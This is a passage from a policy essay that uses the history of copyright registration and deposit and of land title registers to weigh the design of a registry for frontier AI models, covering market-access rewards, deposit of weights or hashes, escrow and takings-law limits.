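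The register also helped the court. Each work had a unique registration number, so the parties could agree on exactly how many works the settlement covered. The entries were less useful for finding the owners, so the settlement's administrator also had to gather addresses from more than 170 publishers, writers' associations, commercial databases and web searches. It eventually sent notices that did not bounce back for 99.5 percent of the works.

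Many authors learned from the case that their publishers had never registered their books. The Authors Guild's *Survey Results Detail Publishers’ Failure to Register Authors’ Copyrights* covers 864 books, and authors said the publisher had broken a promise to register 804 of them. The guild warns that authors with a grievance were more likely to reply, so the true failure rate is lower than in this sample. Books went unregistered because the publisher had to do the paperwork, and for years nobody noticed whether it had. Macmillan, one of the largest publishers, has offered to pay its authors what they lost.

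### Registration as permission to sell books

All these rewards appeal to someone who owns a right and may need to defend it in court, but a frontier developer gains no such right by registering a model. Hadfield proposes rewarding registration with permission to sell. An early English register of books shows how such a reward can work and how a government can misuse it.

The Stationers' Company was the guild of London's printers and booksellers. Its royal charter of 1557 largely restricted printing to its members and let them search for and seize illegal books. A member who had obtained a text paid a small fee to enter its title in the company's register, and other members could not then print it. In November 1623 Edward Blount and Isaac Jaggard entered sixteen Shakespeare plays that no other member had entered, because they were about to publish the first collected edition of his plays.

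The government used the same guild to control what people read. Under the Licensing Act of 1662, a printer needed a licence from an official censor and an entry in the Stationers' register before printing almost any book. Bishops licensed theology, judges licensed law books, and a secretary of state licensed history and politics. The company had good reason to help enforce the Act, since a search for seditious books could also turn up pirated copies of its members' books. Some writers published without a licence or an entry, as John Milton did in 1644 with *Areopagitica*, his attack on an earlier licensing order.

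Parliament let the licensing law lapse in 1695, but the register survived. The copyright statute of 1710 opened it to people outside the guild and required an entry from any owner who wanted to claim the statute's penalties against pirates. In case the guild's clerk refused to register an outsider, the statute let the owner get the same protection by advertising the refusal in the official *Gazette*.

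The Stationers' register therefore operated both with and without censorship. An entry was a clerical record, and the censor's power came from the separate licence. But once a government has made registration a condition of sale, it needs only one more rule to make official approval a condition of registration.

### Checking a model before buying it

Hadfield would enforce the ban on unregistered models by penalizing commercial buyers who failed to check a model's registration. She compares this with employers' duty to check that new workers have permission to work in the country, and with the checks banks make before opening a company's account. A developer that wanted customers would have to register, even if it was based abroad.

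Buyers would have to keep checking a model's registration after the purchase. Hadfield suggests that software might confirm it every time a customer's program sends the model a request, so that officials could quickly stop the model's use by suspending its registration. She gives the example of a developer reporting a dangerous ability that other developers have not yet tested for.

Such a system would need a rule for what happens if the registry's computers fail. If customers' software stopped whenever it got no answer, a fault in a government office could shut down hospitals' AI tools across the country. But if the software kept running, anyone who could block the check could defeat a suspension. Web browsers have faced a similar choice when checking whether a website's security certificate is still valid, and they have commonly let the user continue. As a sensible compromise, the registry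 could issue each model a digital certificate that lasts a day or two. A short breakdown would then do no harm, though a suspension would take a day or two to reach everyone.

Buyers would also suffer for a developer's mistakes, as authors suffered for their publishers' mistakes in the Bartz case. A hospital can check whether a registration is valid today, but it cannot make the developer file the next update. Large customers would probably write the duty to file into their contracts, as the Authors Guild now advises authors to do with publishers.

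Critics can object that a register with these powers over sales amounts to a licence. Hadfield replies that her registry would set no standard for entry.

That reply answers half of the objection well, because many registers do accept whatever a company files. American medical device companies have to register their factories and list their products, and neither step means that officials have approved a device. But Hadfield also gives pesticides as an example of registration, and the Environmental Protection Agency registers a pesticide only after deciding that it is safe enough to sell. Since the word "registration" covers both arrangements, a legislature could move from one to the other without changing the name of the law.

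The other half of the objection concerns suspension, which in Hadfield's example is prompted by a developer's own filing. A company that tests thoroughly and reports an alarming result could lose its customers while a less careful rival keeps selling. Developers would soon test less or describe their results vaguely, which would ruin the register as a source of information. The law could reduce this danger by listing the grounds for suspension, setting a short time limit on emergency orders and giving developers a quick appeal to a court. Officials should also have to test rival models for the same ability before suspending the one whose developer reported it.

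A registry also needs a safeguard for applicants it turns away. Under both the 1710 statute and section 411(a), they can still get the main benefit of registration. A model registry could offer similar protection by treating a complete filing as valid after a fixed number of days unless officials give a written reason for refusing it.

### What a frontier developer would want

Access to customers is by far the most valuable reward for registering. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, nearly four times what New York would fine it for going a full year without a disclosure statement. A rule that kept businesses from buying an unregistered developer's product would therefore be much harder to ignore than the fine. China already uses a version of this reward, since a provider must file before it can lawfully open a generative AI service to the public.

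Denying market access does not put pressure on a company that uses its best system only for its own research, because that system has no customers to check its registration. A suspension also cannot stop people from using copies of an open model they have already downloaded. Hadfield treated open models as too small to count as frontier models, but open models have since passed GPT-4, on which she based her original threshold. Officials would still need fines and the power to demand information for both internal and open models.

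Governments could start by requiring registration for the models they buy. Companies that bid for American federal contracts already have to register in a database of suppliers, and a contracting agency could ask for a model's registration number on the same form. This rule would apply only to the government's suppliers, so it would raise fewer objections about licensing than a ban on private sales of unregistered models. It would give developers that want public contracts a reason to register, and some banks and hospitals might copy the requirement. A developer that sells mainly to consumers could ignore it.

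Developers facing lawsuits over harm from their models would be eager for a liability defence, but a full defence would be a mistake because the registry would not have checked whether the model was safe. A company could file a list of weak tests and then use its registration to defeat the claims of people its model had injured. A narrower benefit could follow section 410(c). If a developer filed on time, a court could presume that it had run the tests it described on the dates it gave, and the injured person could try to prove otherwise. A cautious company might still not register, since its filing could show that it knew about a danger and released the model anyway.

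Being able to use one filing with several governments is worth less to a large developer, which can easily pay people to fill in forms, but it could still improve the filings. A company that prepares one careful account has fewer versions to keep consistent, and officials get filings they can compare. Governments could offer reuse only to developers that file on time, much as section 412 reserves statutory damages for owners who register early. That would encourage companies that already meant to comply to file promptly, but it would do little to bring in a company that wanted to avoid notice.

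## Deposit: handing over a copy of the thing itself

Deposit gives officials the thing itself, or part of it, rather than only the applicant's description, which they have to trust. Copyright law has used deposit for two purposes. A deposited copy identifies what an owner claims, so that a judge can compare it with a suspected copy years later. It also gives a public library a free book.

Legislators long treated identifying a work and supplying a library as a single job, because one printed volume could do both. But a sample is enough to identify a work, and it can sit in a warehouse. A library needs the complete work, in a good edition that people can read.

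### Title pages and missing books

The 1790 act required a title page to be deposited with the local court clerk and the finished book with the Secretary of State. According to Mostly IP History, about 50,000 of the title pages survive, out of roughly 150,000 registrations before 1870. Most of the books never reached Washington, including many that were on sale. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet, in her notes on Rosen's talk about these records, reports that about 30 percent of the title pages belong to "ghost books" that never came out.

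Judges nevertheless treated the Washington copy as essential. A separate law had required Wheaton to give the State Department eighty copies of each volume of his court reports. In his 1834 case against Peters, the Supreme Court held that he still had to deposit one more under the copyright act.

In 1846 Congress also told copyright owners to send one copy each to the Smithsonian Institution and the Library of Congress. A federal court ruled in 1850 that an owner who ignored this duty kept the copyright. Few owners complied, and Congress dropped the requirement in 1859.

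The 1870 act brought registration and deposit together at the Library of Congress and ordered the court clerks to send in their old records. Most arrived, though a researcher in 1934 found "a disordered array of dusty volumes and boxes." Delivery of new works improved greatly, to about four in five of the titles entered in the last decades of the century. The penalty was forfeiture both before and after 1870, so it cannot explain the change. A likelier reason is that the Secretary of State had no use for the books, whereas the Library wanted them and could see from its own register which were missing.

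The 1909 act relaxed the timing by requiring owners to deposit copies "promptly" after publication but taking away the copyright only if they ignored a formal demand from the Copyright Office. In *Washingtonian Publishing Co. v. Pearson* (1939), a magazine had waited fourteen months to deposit an issue, and in the meantime a book had copied one of its articles. The Supreme Court let the magazine sue because the office could have demanded the copies at any time but hadn't. After that, an owner could safely wait to deposit copies until the office asked for them or the owner wanted to sue.

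### The British Museum goes after publishers

Britain's first copyright statute, of 1710, required nine copies of each book for the royal library, the universities and a few other libraries. Booksellers argued that the requirement covered only registered books, so they left expensive books off the register or entered just one volume of a set. In 1812 a court held that publishers owed the copies whether or not they registered. By then the deposit had been discouraging registration for a century. A model registry that demanded something burdensome from everyone who filed would risk the same result.

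The Copyright Act of 1842 entitled the British Museum to a copy of every new book. A publisher who sent nothing kept the copyright but owed a fine of up to £5 plus the value of the book. Many sent nothing. In 1850 the museum's trustees put Antonio Panizzi, who ran the department of printed books, in charge of enforcement. He wrote to publishers who had fallen behind and took some of them to court, including Henry Bohn, one of the best known in London. Deposits rose sharply over the next few years. British publishing was growing too, so Panizzi's work does not explain the whole increase. But neither the law nor the fine had changed, which suggests that a small penalty can work if the official enforcing it wants the deposits.

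In 2013 Britain extended legal deposit to digital works. The British Library and five other libraries can now use their own software to collect British websites, so the publisher of a free site usually has nothing to send. To protect sales, the law lets each library show a digital item only on library premises and to only one reader at a time.

Storing digital works also creates a security problem. In October 2023 criminals broke into the British Library's computers, stole about 600 gigabytes of data, much of it personal, and disabled most of its online services for months. The library still had secure copies of its digital collections, but readers could not use them.

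### Source code with the secrets blacked out

Computer programs forced American officials to treat the two purposes separately. To register a program, an owner deposits only "identifying portions", normally the first and last 25 pages of the *source code*, the text that programmers write. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Help* page on deposits counts 40 lines as a page, so the deposit is 2,000 lines, or 0.2 percent of a million-line program. According to the Office's *Mandatory Deposit* page, the Library of Congress can still demand the complete published program for its collection under a different section of the act, even if the owner thought they had already complied.

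Even 50 pages can contain trade secrets, and the copyright act makes deposits open to public inspection. In the 1980s software companies asked for exemptions so often that the U.S. Copyright Office found the requests burdensome. It settled the matter with a rule in 1989. An owner with secrets to protect can now choose among several deposits, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Deposit of copies and phonorecords for copyright registration*:

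- the first and last 25 pages of source code with the secrets blocked out, provided that more remains visible than hidden;
- the first and last 10 pages with nothing blocked out;
- the first and last 25 pages of *object code*, the version that a computer runs and people can hardly read, plus 10 consecutive pages of source code.

If an owner blocks out part of the code, an "appreciable amount" of original code must stay visible so that an examiner can see evidence of authorship. An owner may also deposit object code alone. The office then registers the program under its "rule of doubt" and warns that it has not determined whether the deposit contains anything copyright protects.

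Few owners used these protections at first. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Registration of Claims to Copyright Deposit Requirements for Computer Programs* (1989) reports that more than 90 percent of applicants still sent 50 complete pages, although some exemptions were automatic. Many excerpts presumably contained nothing secret. But Crowell & Moring's *GEICO Earns Victory at Intersection Between Copyright and Trade Secret Law* (2020) describes a software company, Capricorn, that registered code without blocking out the secrets it later accused the insurer GEICO of misusing. The court rejected Capricorn's argument that the secrets were safe because it had registered only part of the program. A model registry should make confidentiality automatic, since even companies with lawyers fail to ask for it.

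The U.S. Copyright Office takes a different approach to secure tests, such as admissions exams whose questions will be used again. The applicant uploads a redacted copy and a short questionnaire. If the test seems eligible, an examiner looks at the full version in person or, as the office explained in 2023, by secure video. After an in-person examination, the office returns the full copy and keeps only the redacted one, so the full test can't be stolen from its files.

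### The publisher who refused

By 1989, copyright no longer depended on fulfilling the duty to send books to the Library of Congress. Congress had replaced loss of copyright with a fine as the penalty for ignoring a demand for copies. When Congress was preparing to join the Berne Convention, a committee report noted that owners who failed to deposit did not forfeit any copyright protection, a passage quoted in *Valancourt Books v. Perlmutter* (2021). This kept the duty compatible with the treaty, but it also meant that owners got nothing in exchange for their books.

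Valancourt Books is a small press that reprints rare fiction from its founder's home in Richmond, Virginia, and prints copies only to order. In June 2018 the Copyright Office demanded one copy each of 341 titles. Valancourt replied the next day that it could not afford the cost of more than $2,500, and offered to sell the government any of the books at cost. It had already given the Library of Congress some of them under a separate cataloguing programme, but the office said those copies did not count, as the Supreme Court had once ruled about Wheaton's eighty copies. The office cut the list to 240 titles, because some contained only public-domain material, and again threatened fines. At $250 a title, the fines could have reached $60,000, plus the retail price of the books and another $2,500 for wilful refusal.

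Valancourt sued under the Takings Clause of the Constitution, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The trial court ruled for the government in 2021. It saw deposit as a condition of copyright that Valancourt had accepted by printing copyright notices in its books.

In August 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington reversed. Chief Judge Srinivasan's opinion in *Valancourt Books, LLC v. Garland* (2023) relies on two earlier Supreme Court cases. In the first, from 1984, the pesticide maker Monsanto had to disclose trade secrets to register its products. The Court allowed this because Monsanto knew the terms and received valuable permission to sell a dangerous chemical. In the second, from 2015, the Horne family had to hand part of their raisin crop to the government. The government argued that in return they received the right to sell the rest.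 The Court found no exchange, because selling your own raisins is an ordinary use of property, and held that the government had to pay.

The demand for Valancourt's books was like the demand for the Hornes' raisins. Copyright is automatic, and an owner keeps it even after ignoring a demand for copies. The government could not name any additional benefit that an owner gained by depositing copies. Valancourt could have paid the fine and kept the books, but this did not help the government's case, because the Hornes had faced a fine as well.

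As a fallback, the government argued that Valancourt could have avoided the demand by giving up its copyrights. Srinivasan replied that nobody had told Valancourt this. The government first mentioned the option in its court papers, and the Copyright Office's manual described only a $125 procedure for recording that a copyright had been abandoned. He left open whether the demand would be lawful if owners could give up their copyrights for free and the option were well advertised. The court also did not decide whether the government could demand electronic copies, which the government had offered to accept during the case.

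### How the Copyright Office responded

The U.S. Department of Justice (2024) told Congress in April 2024 that it disagreed with the decision but would not appeal. It said the Copyright Office intended to let owners send electronic copies, be flexible about hardship, and explain in its demand letters that an owner who gave up the copyright owed nothing. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Mandatory Deposits* page now lists works in which the publisher claims no copyright as exempt.

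The department also argued that the ruling does not protect publishers who acquire exclusive rights by contract, and most demands go to such publishers. It reasoned that they chose to obtain the benefits of copyright and so accepted the burdens too. That distinction looks weak, because a publisher that bought its rights gains no more by depositing than Valancourt did.

Hansen (2026), in *The Library of Congress's Essential Role in Digital Preservation*, suggests building the whole system around the question the court left open, by giving every owner a real choice between depositing a work and dedicating it to the public domain. Almost nobody would give up a copyright to save the price of one book, so the Library would probably get its copies. A sceptical judge might ask whether this counts as an exchange if almost every owner makes the same choice.

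Demands were never the Library's main source of copies. From October 2012 to the end of 2018 the U.S. Copyright Office demanded 27,847 titles, or about 4,500 a year. In fiscal 2025 it transferred 503,389 works, worth $57.8 million, to the Library, according to its *Annual Report FY 2025*. Registration supplied 78 percent of the printed books, from owners who wanted its legal benefits. Most of the unregistered material consisted of periodicals and of e-books and electronic journals that publishers provided under negotiated agreements with convenient terms.

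### What a developer could deposit

McKernon and colleagues propose that developers describe their models, and the 2023 commentary rejected depositing the models themselves. A developer could hand over several other things, including evidence that would let officials check its descriptions later.

| Deposit | What officials could learn | Cost of a theft | Risk of a takings claim |
|---|---|---|---|
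| Weights | How the exact model behaves, if they can run it | Enormous and irreversible | High |
| System card | What the developer told the public, and when | None, if already published | Very low |
| Evaluation results | What the developer found, and whether its summary is fair | Moderate; some records could help attackers | Low for summaries, higher for secret methods |
| Hash of the weights | Whether a file produced later is the registered model | Almost none | Very low |
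| Documents in escrow | Nothing until an agreed event, then everything deposited | Depends on the contents and the lock | Moderate |

A model's weights are the closest equivalent to a complete book. A model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on one portable drive. Officials would learn nothing from reading the weights. To run the model, they would need at least ten chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each, and staff who knew how to use them. They could then test the model without the developer filtering its answers or seeing their questions. They could also retrain it to find out how easily its safeguards can be removed, and repeat a test years after the developer had withdrawn the model from sale.

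But a thief would get the same abilities, along with a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and no court order could bring the copy back. A registry with every developer's weights would be a better target than any single company, and it would probably have a smaller security budget. Open models are an exception, since anyone can download them. A registry could save its own copies, as the British libraries do with websites, in case the developer later removes them.

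A *system card* is a document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities, the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. Developers publish most system cards on their own websites, where they can later revise them. A dated official copy would show what a company had said about a risk before something went wrong. The registry could collect these pages itself, so developers would not have to submit anything.

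Evaluation results are more informative for their size than anything else on the list. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed 95 percent of attempts at a dangerous task. The full records might show that a software fault stopped most of those attempts, and the reassuring figure would then mean little. But the records may also contain working instructions for an attack, and they would show rivals how the company tests. In a compromise modeled on the source-code rule, a developer could deposit the test design, the scores and a sample of answers with the hazardous parts blocked out, and officials could examine the rest on its premises, as they do with secure tests.

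The rule would not work for the weights themselves. A reader can learn something about how a program works from fifty pages of its source code, but 2,000 parameters out of a trillion are just a list of numbers. A *cryptographic hash* identifies the whole file better and reveals less. It is a short string that a standard formula computes from the file. The SHA-256 formula, for example, produces 64 characters from a file of any size. Anyone who runs the same file through the formula gets the same string, and changing a single parameter produces a completely different one. The formula is designed so that nobody can work backwards from the string to the file or construct another file that matches it.

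A hash does not show whether a model is safe, and a developer could file the hash of a useless file without anyone noticing until an inspection. Converting a model to a more compact number format changes its hash but barely changes its behavior, so a developer would need to file a hash for each version it puts into service. If the developer deletes the weights, there is nothing left to compare with the hash, so filing one makes sense only if the law also requires the developer to keep the file for some years.

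Hashes also work for documents, but an outsider could discover a short secret, such as a test score between 0 and 100, by hashing every possible value. Adding a long random string to the document before hashing it prevents this.

In *escrow*, a third party stores something and releases it only when an agreed event occurs. Businesses already use escrow for software they depend on, so they can get the source code if the supplier goes bankrupt. An AI developer could deposit its full test records, or even encrypted weights, for release after a serious incident or if the company closed. If one agent held the encrypted file and another held the key, a thief would have to steal from both to use the weights. Escrow is most useful when a developer no longer exists or no longer cooperates, because officials can inspect other developers' files where they are.

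### Whether the takings argument reaches models

Valancourt's victory covered physical books. Uploading a copy of a model leaves the developer with the original, so a judge might not treat the upload as a seizure of property. The developer would do better to argue, as Monsanto did, that trade secrets are property and lose their value once others know them.

The outcome would then depend on what the developer gets in return. If a law simply demanded the weights and fined companies that refused, it would look much like the duty that Valancourt defeated. If it made deposit a condition of selling a model, the government would compare frontier models with pesticides. Developers would compare them with raisins, since selling software is an ordinary business that has never needed permission.

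This is awkward for Hadfield's design. Her assurance that the registry sets no standard makes the registry easier to accept politically, but a state that claims to grant nothing special has a weaker case for demanding valuable secrets in exchange. A licence granted after a safety review would fit the Monsanto case much better, as would an optional benefit such as eligibility for government contracts.

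The pesticide law at issue in Monsanto had for several years promised companies that some of their data would stay confidential. The Court held that the government might have to pay if it then disclosed that data or used it to help rivals. A registry should therefore state before the first filing who may see a deposit and for what purpose, and legislators should be wary of loosening those terms for deposits already made.

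Requiring developers to deposit a model with a private escrow agent could still be a taking. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that New York had taken a landlord's property by making her accept a private cable company's equipment on her building. Requiring a hash is much safer legally, because a hash gives the state no use of the model. Even if a demand is a taking, the Constitution requires only that the government pay for what it takes. Paying for Valancourt's books would have cost less than the lawsuit, but a court could value a secret model at an enormous sum.

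These limits apply to American governments. To evaluate a model, the European Commission can ask for access through its programming interface or for its source code, though some trade agreements restrict demands for source code. Such access lets officials examine a model without storing a copy.

An American registry could get most of the same benefit by combining hashes with inspection. Suppose a developer releases a model in March, registers hashes of its weights and full test records, and must keep the originals for five years. In May somebody uses the model to attack a hospital, and in June the developer replaces it with a new version. In August investigators visit the company, ask for the March weights and test records, and compare their hashes with the registered ones. If the hashes match, the investigators know that nobody has rewritten the records since the attack, and they can run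 their own tests of the March model on the company's machines. If a hash doesn't match or a file is missing, the developer has broken the rule on keeping the originals, and the violation is easy to prove in court.

The investigators would still need to show that the attacker had used that version. If the company's logs contain the conversations, the investigators can feed the attacker's questions into the March model and measure how likely it was to produce the recorded answers. A developer could prevent this check by keeping no logs, so the duty to keep records would have to cover logs too.

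## Checking entries and keeping them current: land titles

Deposited hashes help investigators test a developer's account after something has gone wrong. Land registrars in England, Ireland and Australia try to settle the facts before a buyer relies on them, while most American counties only record deeds.

### One house under two systems

Suppose that in 1995 a forger sold an empty plot belonging to Clara, who lived abroad. The buyer suspected nothing and built a house on it. In 2026 he sells the property to Ben for $400,000, of which $100,000 is for the land. A year later Clara comes home and asks for her plot back.

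| Step | Deed recording | Title registration |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | Ben's lawyer finds and reads decades of old deeds | Ben's lawyer reads one entry |
| The sale | The seller signs a deed, and no official has to approve it | Ben becomes the legal owner only when the registrar accepts the transfer |
| Afterwards | The office dates and files the deed | The entry names Ben as owner |
| Clara appears | She gets the property but must pay Ben $300,000 for the house | Ben keeps the property |
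| Who loses $100,000 | Ben or his title insurer | A public fund, which pays Clara |

The last two rows use the simplified rules from *A Question of Title* (Miceli, Munneke and colleagues, 2008), which compares the two systems. The forgery costs somebody $100,000 under either system, but registration lets Ben keep his home and spreads the loss among everyone who pays into the fund. Registration also gives an official a chance to stop the forger in 1995.

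England and Wales have a state guarantee of this kind, according to the official notes in the Lord Chancellor's Department's *Land Registration Act 2002* (2002). The guarantee takes a lot of work. HM Land Registry's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) reports that the office has 7,193 employees and prevented 63 fraudulent registrations. The office typically asks applicants to supply or correct information about 800,000 times a year. It completes nearly half of all applications within a week, but Today's Conveyancer's *‘Meaningful progress’ in outstanding applications, HMLR annual report reveals* reports that 433,000 were still waiting. In 2023 the slowest applications had been waiting nearly 20 months.

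### The first English register

England's land register opened in October 1862 with a chief registrar and a staff of six. *The Times* predicted that the registrar's certificate would soon be the only accepted proof of owning an estate. But registration was voluntary, and the *Land Registry Act 1862* set demanding requirements for a guaranteed title. The owner had to prove a title that a court would make a buyer accept, provide an exact description of the land, and swear that he had disclosed every relevant document. The registrar then advertised the claim for at least three months and sent a copy to the occupier and landlord of every adjoining property, any of whom could object.

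The demand for exact boundaries did particular harm. A royal commission explained in 1870 that most buyers had been happy to take a field up to the hedge without asking on which side the boundary ran. The registrar's notices made the neighbours ask, which started quarrels between people who "only desire to remain at peace". The House of Lords quoted this passage more than a century later in *Alan Wibberley Building Ltd v Insley* (reported in Estates Gazette).

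Owners registered only 411 titles in the 13 years before a new act replaced the scheme, according to Chest of Books' *The System In England*, a reprint of an old textbook. HM Land Registry's *1862 Act Register* counts almost 2,000 properties, but that includes plots later sold from registered estates. The office numbered applications as they arrived and had reached 650 when the new act took over. If the 411 and 650 figures are both right, more than a third of the early applications never led to a registration. Some entries also fell out of date, and the office later closed them and registered the land again.

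The Land Transfer Act of 1875 dropped exact boundaries. The map on an English title now shows only a boundary's general position unless the owner has had the exact line determined, a rule that *Practice guide 77* traces through to the present statute. The register therefore leaves some boundary disputes unresolved. The case in which the Lords quoted the commission concerned a tiny strip of garden in Staffordshire. That land was unregistered, but a register with general boundaries would not have settled the dispute either.

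A model registry could adopt the same rule for training compute. Developers far above the threshold could report a rough figure, and officials could demand an exact calculation only from developers close to it.

The 1875 act reduced the paperwork, but this did not persuade owners to register. Mayer and Pemberton (2000), in *A Short History of Land Registration in England and Wales*, report that the act was no more successful than its predecessor and that the office came to depend on a few building estates. American authors had likewise responded more to the benefits of copyright registration than to the trouble of filing. The 1875 act had no fund to compensate people for mistakes, so registration gave owners less security than it does today.

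### Making registration part of a sale

Parliament made registration compulsory in 1897, but only when land changed hands, and only in counties that agreed to it. Lawyers, who earned fees from searching old deeds, had helped defeat at least seven bills, and Parliament gave counties a veto to win the lawyers' consent. London's council voted in favour, and the first compulsory registration there, of a pub called the Devonshire Arms, took place on 9 January 1899. Northamptonshire tried to follow in 1902, but the professional men on its council voted the motion down.

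A 1925 act let the government extend compulsory registration on its own initiative, but only after ten years. Registration became compulsory in Eastbourne, which volunteered, in 1926, in Middlesex in 1937, and in Surrey in 1952, after solicitors there had forced a public inquiry. It became compulsory in the last areas on 1 December 1990, 128 years after the register opened.

| Year | Titles | Share of land registered |
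|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 1 million | |
| 1975 | 5 million | |
| 1990 | 10 million | |
| 2005 | | About 50% |
| 2012 | | About 80% |
| 2019 | | 86% |
| 2026 | Over 27 million | Over 90% |

An owner who simply keeps the land still does not have to register it. A buyer must apply within two months. If he misses the deadline, the transfer becomes void and legal ownership returns to the seller, who must hold the land for the buyer's benefit. The buyer keeps the value of the house but will struggle to sell it or borrow against it. A bank that has lent him the money needs a valid mortgage, so it has good reason to make sure his lawyer files. When the duty arises, the buyer usually already has a lawyer, a set of deeds and a lender, so registering adds little work.

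Parliament gradually added other events that trigger registration, including gifts, first mortgages and longer leases. The method works poorly for land that seldom changes hands. In 2002 the Lord Chancellor's Department thought that perhaps a fifth of freehold titles were unregistered, but three years later the register still covered only half the land. Sales had brought ordinary houses onto the register, but not large estates and public land. An AI registry could likewise list most developers and still miss a large share of frontier training if the few unlisted developers were big.

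HM Land Registry's *Registering land for more than 150 years* (2019) put the growth from these triggers at just over 1 percent of the land a year. But coverage rose by about 30 percentage points between 2005 and 2012. At the rate reported in 2019, the triggers would have added only seven or eight of those points. Most of the rest probably came from a campaign to persuade large landowners such as the Crown Estate, the Church Commissioners and the National Trust to register voluntarily. Contacting frontier developers directly would be even easier, because there are only a handful of them.

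The office also admitted that it held no data on unregistered land and had to search other records to find out what was missing. An AI registry will have the same problem with unregistered models, and it will have no map to show where the gaps are.

A contract for computing power may be the closest equivalent in AI to a house sale. A company planning a huge training run usually has to rent or buy thousands of chips, and the supplier could require a registration number before delivering them, much as a mortgage lender requires a registered title. Unlike a check by customers, this would cover models that the developer never intends to sell. It would miss developers that already own enough chips, just as registration at sale misses land that a family never sells, so officials would still have to approach those developers themselves.

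### Torrens in South Australia and Chicago

Robert Torrens took a different approach. He had spent 13 years as chief customs officer in Adelaide, where a single certificate showed who owned each ship, and he thought land could work the same way. The Government of South Australia's *History of the Torrens system* describes the colony's problems with land deeds, including missing owners, inaccurate district maps and early deeds that gave neither the size nor the position of a plot.

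Torrens got his bill through the colony's parliament with little opposition. Any freehold land the Crown granted from 1 July 1858 had to go onto the register, and owners of land granted earlier could apply to add it. The registrar cancelled the seller's title at each sale and issued a new one, so nobody had to trace past deeds. The Spectator reported in 1859 that a small percentage charge on registered estates paid for a fund to compensate people who lost land through an error. All the Australian colonies had adopted the system by 1870.

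Torrens had the advantage of working in a young colony, where each new land grant enlarged the register. Even so, *Bringing Land Under the Real Property Act 1886 (SA)*, a fact sheet from the South Australian Law Reform Institute, notes that some old parcels remain outside it. A model registry could also grow by registering new entries, and it could finish sooner because AI models don't last as long as land. A law could cover only models trained after a certain date, and developers would retire most of the older ones within a few years anyway. The main exceptions would be open models that people had already downloaded.

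Illinois passed the first Torrens law in the United States in 1895. The courts struck it down, and McCall's *The Torrens System* reports that the legislature passed an amended version in 1897. Nineteen states eventually had such laws, but *Torrens Titles and Title Insurance* found that they were used substantially only in Massachusetts, Minnesota, Los Angeles and Cook County, which includes Chicago. Owners in New York County (Manhattan) had registered fewer than 40 titles by July 1921, according to Chest of Books' *The System In The United States*.

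The Chicago fire of 1871 destroyed Cook County's land records, which gave the county an unusual reason to want a fresh start. By 1937 about a fifth of its 1.3 million parcels were in the Torrens system, according to Encyclopedia of Chicago's *Torrens Title*. But by then private title insurers had 60 years of new records to search, and lawyers found the insurers quicker than the Torrens office. Owners made only 163 new registrations between 1967 and 1977. Then investors who bought mortgages in bulk refused Torrens certificates as proof of title. The state began to close the system in 1992.

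The model in Miceli and colleagues' study helps explain why so few owners cared. Let L be the value of the land after the usual costs of transferring it, θ the chance that somebody makes a successful claim, and d the extra cost of future transfers under registration. Their equations imply that an owner gains from registering only if

θ² × L > d.

For Ben's plot, L is about $100,000. If the chance of a claim is 1 percent, registration is worth about $10 more to him than recording. If registration adds $500 to the cost of future transfers, he gains only when the chance of a claim exceeds 7 percent. The benefit is small because, in the model, he can buy fairly priced insurance under either system and cares only about the money, not about losing his home. Transfers of registered land in Cook County did cost considerably more, partly because the office was short of staff.

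The model predicts that owners with doubtful titles will choose the guarantee and owners with safe ones will avoid it. Miceli and colleagues found that pattern in sales of commercial and industrial property. A voluntary government guarantee for AI models could likewise attract developers with poor reputations, who would gain most from official backing.

### What other registers check

The U.S. Copyright Office checks more than a deeds office but much less than a land registrar. According to Rosen's *Examining Copyright* (2022), its roughly 125 examiners check that the form is in order, that copyright can protect this sort of work, and that the deposited copy matches the description. They don't compare the work with earlier ones, so they cannot tell whether the applicant copied it, though lying on the form is a crime.

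From 1957 to 1977 the office rejected an average of 2.6 percent of applications and accepted another 11.9 percent only after writing to the applicant. Examiners corrected more than four times as many filings as they rejected, and that may be the more useful part of their work. Rejection rates ranged from 0.6 percent for periodicals to 20 percent for technical drawings. Rosen proposes that applicants in the safest classes should only have to confirm that their work has none of the usual defects, which would free examiners to concentrate on visual art. This would also help reduce delays, since the average application took 309 days in 2009.

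An AI registry could divide its effort in a similar way by confirming addresses automatically and having its engineers check compute figures and test results. It could also publish each company's rate of avoidable errors. HM Land Registry began sharing such figures with law firms and later published them, and a third of its professional customers reduced their error rates. The office was also offering them free training, which may explain some of the improvement.

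No office catches every error, so the law has to specify what happens to an entry that turns out to be wrong. In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), the fabric company Unicolors had registered 31 designs in one application. The rules allowed this only for designs first published together, but Unicolors had initially reserved some for particular customers. It sued the clothing chain H&M for copying one design and won before a jury. H&M then argued that the error made the registration invalid. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that an honest mistake, whether about the facts or the law, does not invalidate a registration. Judges may still treat an applicant who deliberately avoided learning the truth as having known it.

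Entries can also be accurate when filed and become wrong later. Few buyers of American copyrights record the transfer, which adds to the number of *orphan works*, whose owners nobody can find. In 2011 the British Library published a study of 140 books that it might want to digitize. The researchers spent about four hours on each book but could not find the owners of 43 percent of those that were probably in copyright. Britain had no copyright register to search, but an American searcher who finds a forty-year-old entry may do little better.

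Samuelson reports several proposals from a 2013 conference that would put the burden on the buyer. Under one of them, a buyer who did not record the purchase might get only permission to use the work, without the power to exclude others. This resembles the English land rule, under which the buyer suffers if a sale is not registered.

Britain's Register of Overseas Entities shows that a strong incentive to file does not guarantee a useful entry. Since 2022 a foreign company that owns British land has had to tell Companies House, the national company register, who really owns or controls it, and update this information every year. A lawyer, accountant or other regulated professional must verify the details first. The land registries enforce these rules by refusing to register a sale, long lease or mortgage by a company that has not complied.

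In 2023 researchers at the London School of Economics and the University of Warwick examined the entries for about 152,000 properties. For 71 percent of them, essential information about the real owners was missing or closed to the public. Much of this gap was lawful, because many companies named a trustee as the owner and the law kept the details of the trust confidential. A company can therefore fill in its entry correctly without showing readers who owns the property. Officials could see some of the information withheld from the public, and since August 2025 anyone has been able to apply for information about a trust.

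### Which AI entries officials can check

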